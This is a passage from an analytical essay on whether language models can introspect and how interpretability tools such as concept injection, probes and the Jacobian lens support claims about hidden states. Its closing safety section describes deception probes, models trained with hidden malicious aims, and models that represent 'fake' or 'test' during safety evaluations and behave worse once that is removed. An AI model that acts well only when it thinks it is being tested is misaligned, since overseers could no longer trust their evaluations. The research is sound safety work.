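Psychologists can ask people about their mental states. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether a language model can report on its own hidden states by adding a known state and checking whether the model detected it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the method, called *concept injection*. Researchers record the activations associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and later add them to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. They tell the model beforehand that someone might inject a "thought", and ask whether it detects one.

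Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported an injected thought and named it correctly at the start of its answer, before the injection had affected any text from which the model could have inferred it. This is evidence that the report depended on the hidden state itself. However, the paper warns that other details in the model's answers may be invented.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, separately measured whether models could detect an injection and whether they could identify its content, which the original experiment had combined. They tested 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model claimed to detect an injection in trials without one (30 for Qwen, 50 for Llama). Detection of actual injections depended heavily on the layer. At the best layers, Qwen detected 54 per cent of injections and Llama 32 per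 cent, counting only coherent answers. The models named the right concept much less often, at most 14 per cent of the time for Qwen and 13 per cent for Llama.

Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75 per cent were "apple", which was also Llama's most common mistake. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever concept the researchers had injected. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, we would expect their mistakes to be related to it, such as "river" for "ocean".

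Two further experiments helped to separate detection from identification. In one, Lederman and Mahowald put the injected concept's name earlier in the conversation, as if the model had said it, and this raised identification more than detection. In the other, they stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer. Detection hardly changed, but for injections in the later layers the model mentioned the right concept much less often. Correct names also tended to appear later in its answers than wrong ones. These results suggest that Qwen often detected something unusual and then guessed, and that the continuing injection sometimes pushed the guess towards the right word. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 account of how people often invent explanations of their own mental processes without realising it.

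Even the detection result needs care, because the injection also made the model agree with other strange claims. In one setting where the main effect was strong, Qwen reported feeling as though it had hands 29 per cent of the time, and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16 per cent of its coherent answers. It claimed to detect injected thoughts more often than this, so Lederman and Mahowald still conclude that there is some introspection. For injections at many other layers, though, the model was as likely to report an injection in a different model as in itself.

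*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that detection and identification depend on largely different mechanisms inside the network, which supports separating the two. Researchers still disagree about whether to call detection introspection. Some critics regard it as generic anomaly detection, while *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) argues that it counts as introspection if the model's report depends on the internal change and doesn't just translate that change directly into an answer.

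A model's report that something unusual has happened can be reliable without being evidence of what a state represents. So we can't yet use a model's description of a hidden state to confirm a researcher's label for it, unless we have separate evidence that the model can identify that kind of state.

### States that a model can put into words

The strongest recent evidence that some states can be identified comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026. It introduces the *Jacobian lens*, which assigns a direction to each word-like token in the vocabulary. To find a token's direction, the researchers calculate how a small change in a hidden state would alter the model's tendency to produce that token, immediately or later in the text, and average the result over a thousand pieces of text. Projecting a hidden state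 onto these directions gives a list of words that the state tends to make the model produce.

The word for a represented concept often appears in neither the input nor the output. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", its intermediate layers contain a strong component for "spider". Researchers replaced this component with the one for "ant", and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated the experiment with 50 questions that require an unstated intermediate step, choosing the replacement at random from the same category, and the model switched to the answer that fitted the replacement 70 per cent of the time. Swapping the intermediate concept also took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the "spider" component didn't simply contain an "8".

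They also tested whether one state could be used for several purposes. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to match China. Across 16 such questions in four categories, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked well for countries but poorly for number words.

These results meet several of the objections above. The directions come from the model's own weights, not from a flexible map trained to make an algorithm fit. One swap has the right effect on questions that were not used to construct it, which would be hard to explain if the label were wrong. Conceptual role theorists should find the results especially convincing, because the "spider" state takes part in the inferences we would expect. The results still don't settle whether the state represents spiders or only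 text about spiders.

The same study helps explain why reading and intervening so often disagree. The researchers built an ordinary vector for each concept by averaging activations, then split it into the part the Jacobian lens can express and the remainder. The first part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance. When they asked the model to think of something and name it, swapping that part for another concept's moved the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder at equal strength did so in 5 per cent. A probe trained on the whole vector would mostly measure components that have little effect on what the model reports.

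They also repeated concept injection with these directions. Injecting "lightning" while the model read the question led it to name lightning in its answer, though the injection had stopped by then and the word hadn't appeared earlier in the answer. The model named the injected concept in most trials. Without an injection, its most common guess was "elephant". This seems to conflict with the work on Qwen and Llama, but the researchers tested only identification, since they had already written into the model's answer that it had detected a thought. They also chose directions that were easy to put into words. Models may be able to identify some injected states well and others hardly at all.

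A readable state may also influence one task and not another. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and exchanged "Spanish" for "French" in its hidden states. When asked to name the language, the model then answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, even though "Spanish" had been readable in all three tasks. Conversely, when the model broke lines at the right width, it clearly used a character count that the lens didn't show. So the claim that a state represents the language of a passage is incomplete until we specify which tasks the model uses it for.

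Anthropic studied its own models, and the lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. But two outside neuroscientists, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, questioned the report before it was published, and they write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that it changed partly in response.

### Safety claims that rest on hidden states

Developers and regulators might rely on hidden states to decide whether a model is safe to use. Some of these decisions don't require a theory of content. Suppose a company uses a probe to choose which of a model's responses a person should check for deception. It doesn't matter much whether the probed state represents deception or something that accompanies it, as long as the two keep occurring together. The company needs to test the probe on the kinds of conversations its model will have in use, and repeat the test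 after further training.

The reliability of a deception probe's flags also depends on how rare deception is. Suppose a probe catches 95 per cent of deceptive responses and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. If 100 responses in a million are deceptive, it will catch 95 of them and flag about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred will be correct. Such flags may be acceptable for choosing which responses to review, but they would be a poor basis for concluding that a model had lied.

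Claims that something is absent need much stronger evidence. A model may have a plan to mislead its users even if no feature for such a plan is active. A second autoencoder might find a feature that the first one missed, and the model might use information that the Jacobian lens doesn't show, as it did with the character count. The model's own assurance isn't enough either, given how often Qwen answered "apple". To support a claim of absence, researchers could train a model to have a hidden aim and check that their method finds it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports successes of this kind. For example, the lens showed words like "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code. These results show that the lens can find some hidden aims, but not how many it would miss.

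Positive findings can still be very useful. The same study found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in a model's hidden states during safety tests, and removing those components sometimes brought out harmful behaviour that the test had not revealed. This intervention shows that the model's good behaviour depended on the state and that the original test result was too favourable, even if we aren't sure that the state represents "this is a test".

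How much evidence a safety claim needs also depends on which of the three views its author holds.

| View | What "this state represents X" commits one to | Test that bears on it | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Externalist | The state is about X partly because of its normal environment or history, so a duplicate elsewhere might represent something else | Examine the training data and the place of use, and check whether the state tracks X when the input varies | The state's history or normal environment connects it with something other than X, such as the judges' opinion about X |
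| Internalist | Every exact duplicate of the network represents X, wherever it is | Map the state's role with interventions, and search for other interpretations that fit equally well | The state doesn't play the role that X requires, or a rival content fits all the internal facts as well as X does |
| Deflationary | Calling the state a representation of X helps explain how the network performs a given task | Check on new inputs that the state varies with X, and intervene to see whether the task depends on it | The state doesn't vary with X where the network is used, or changing it makes no relevant difference to the task |
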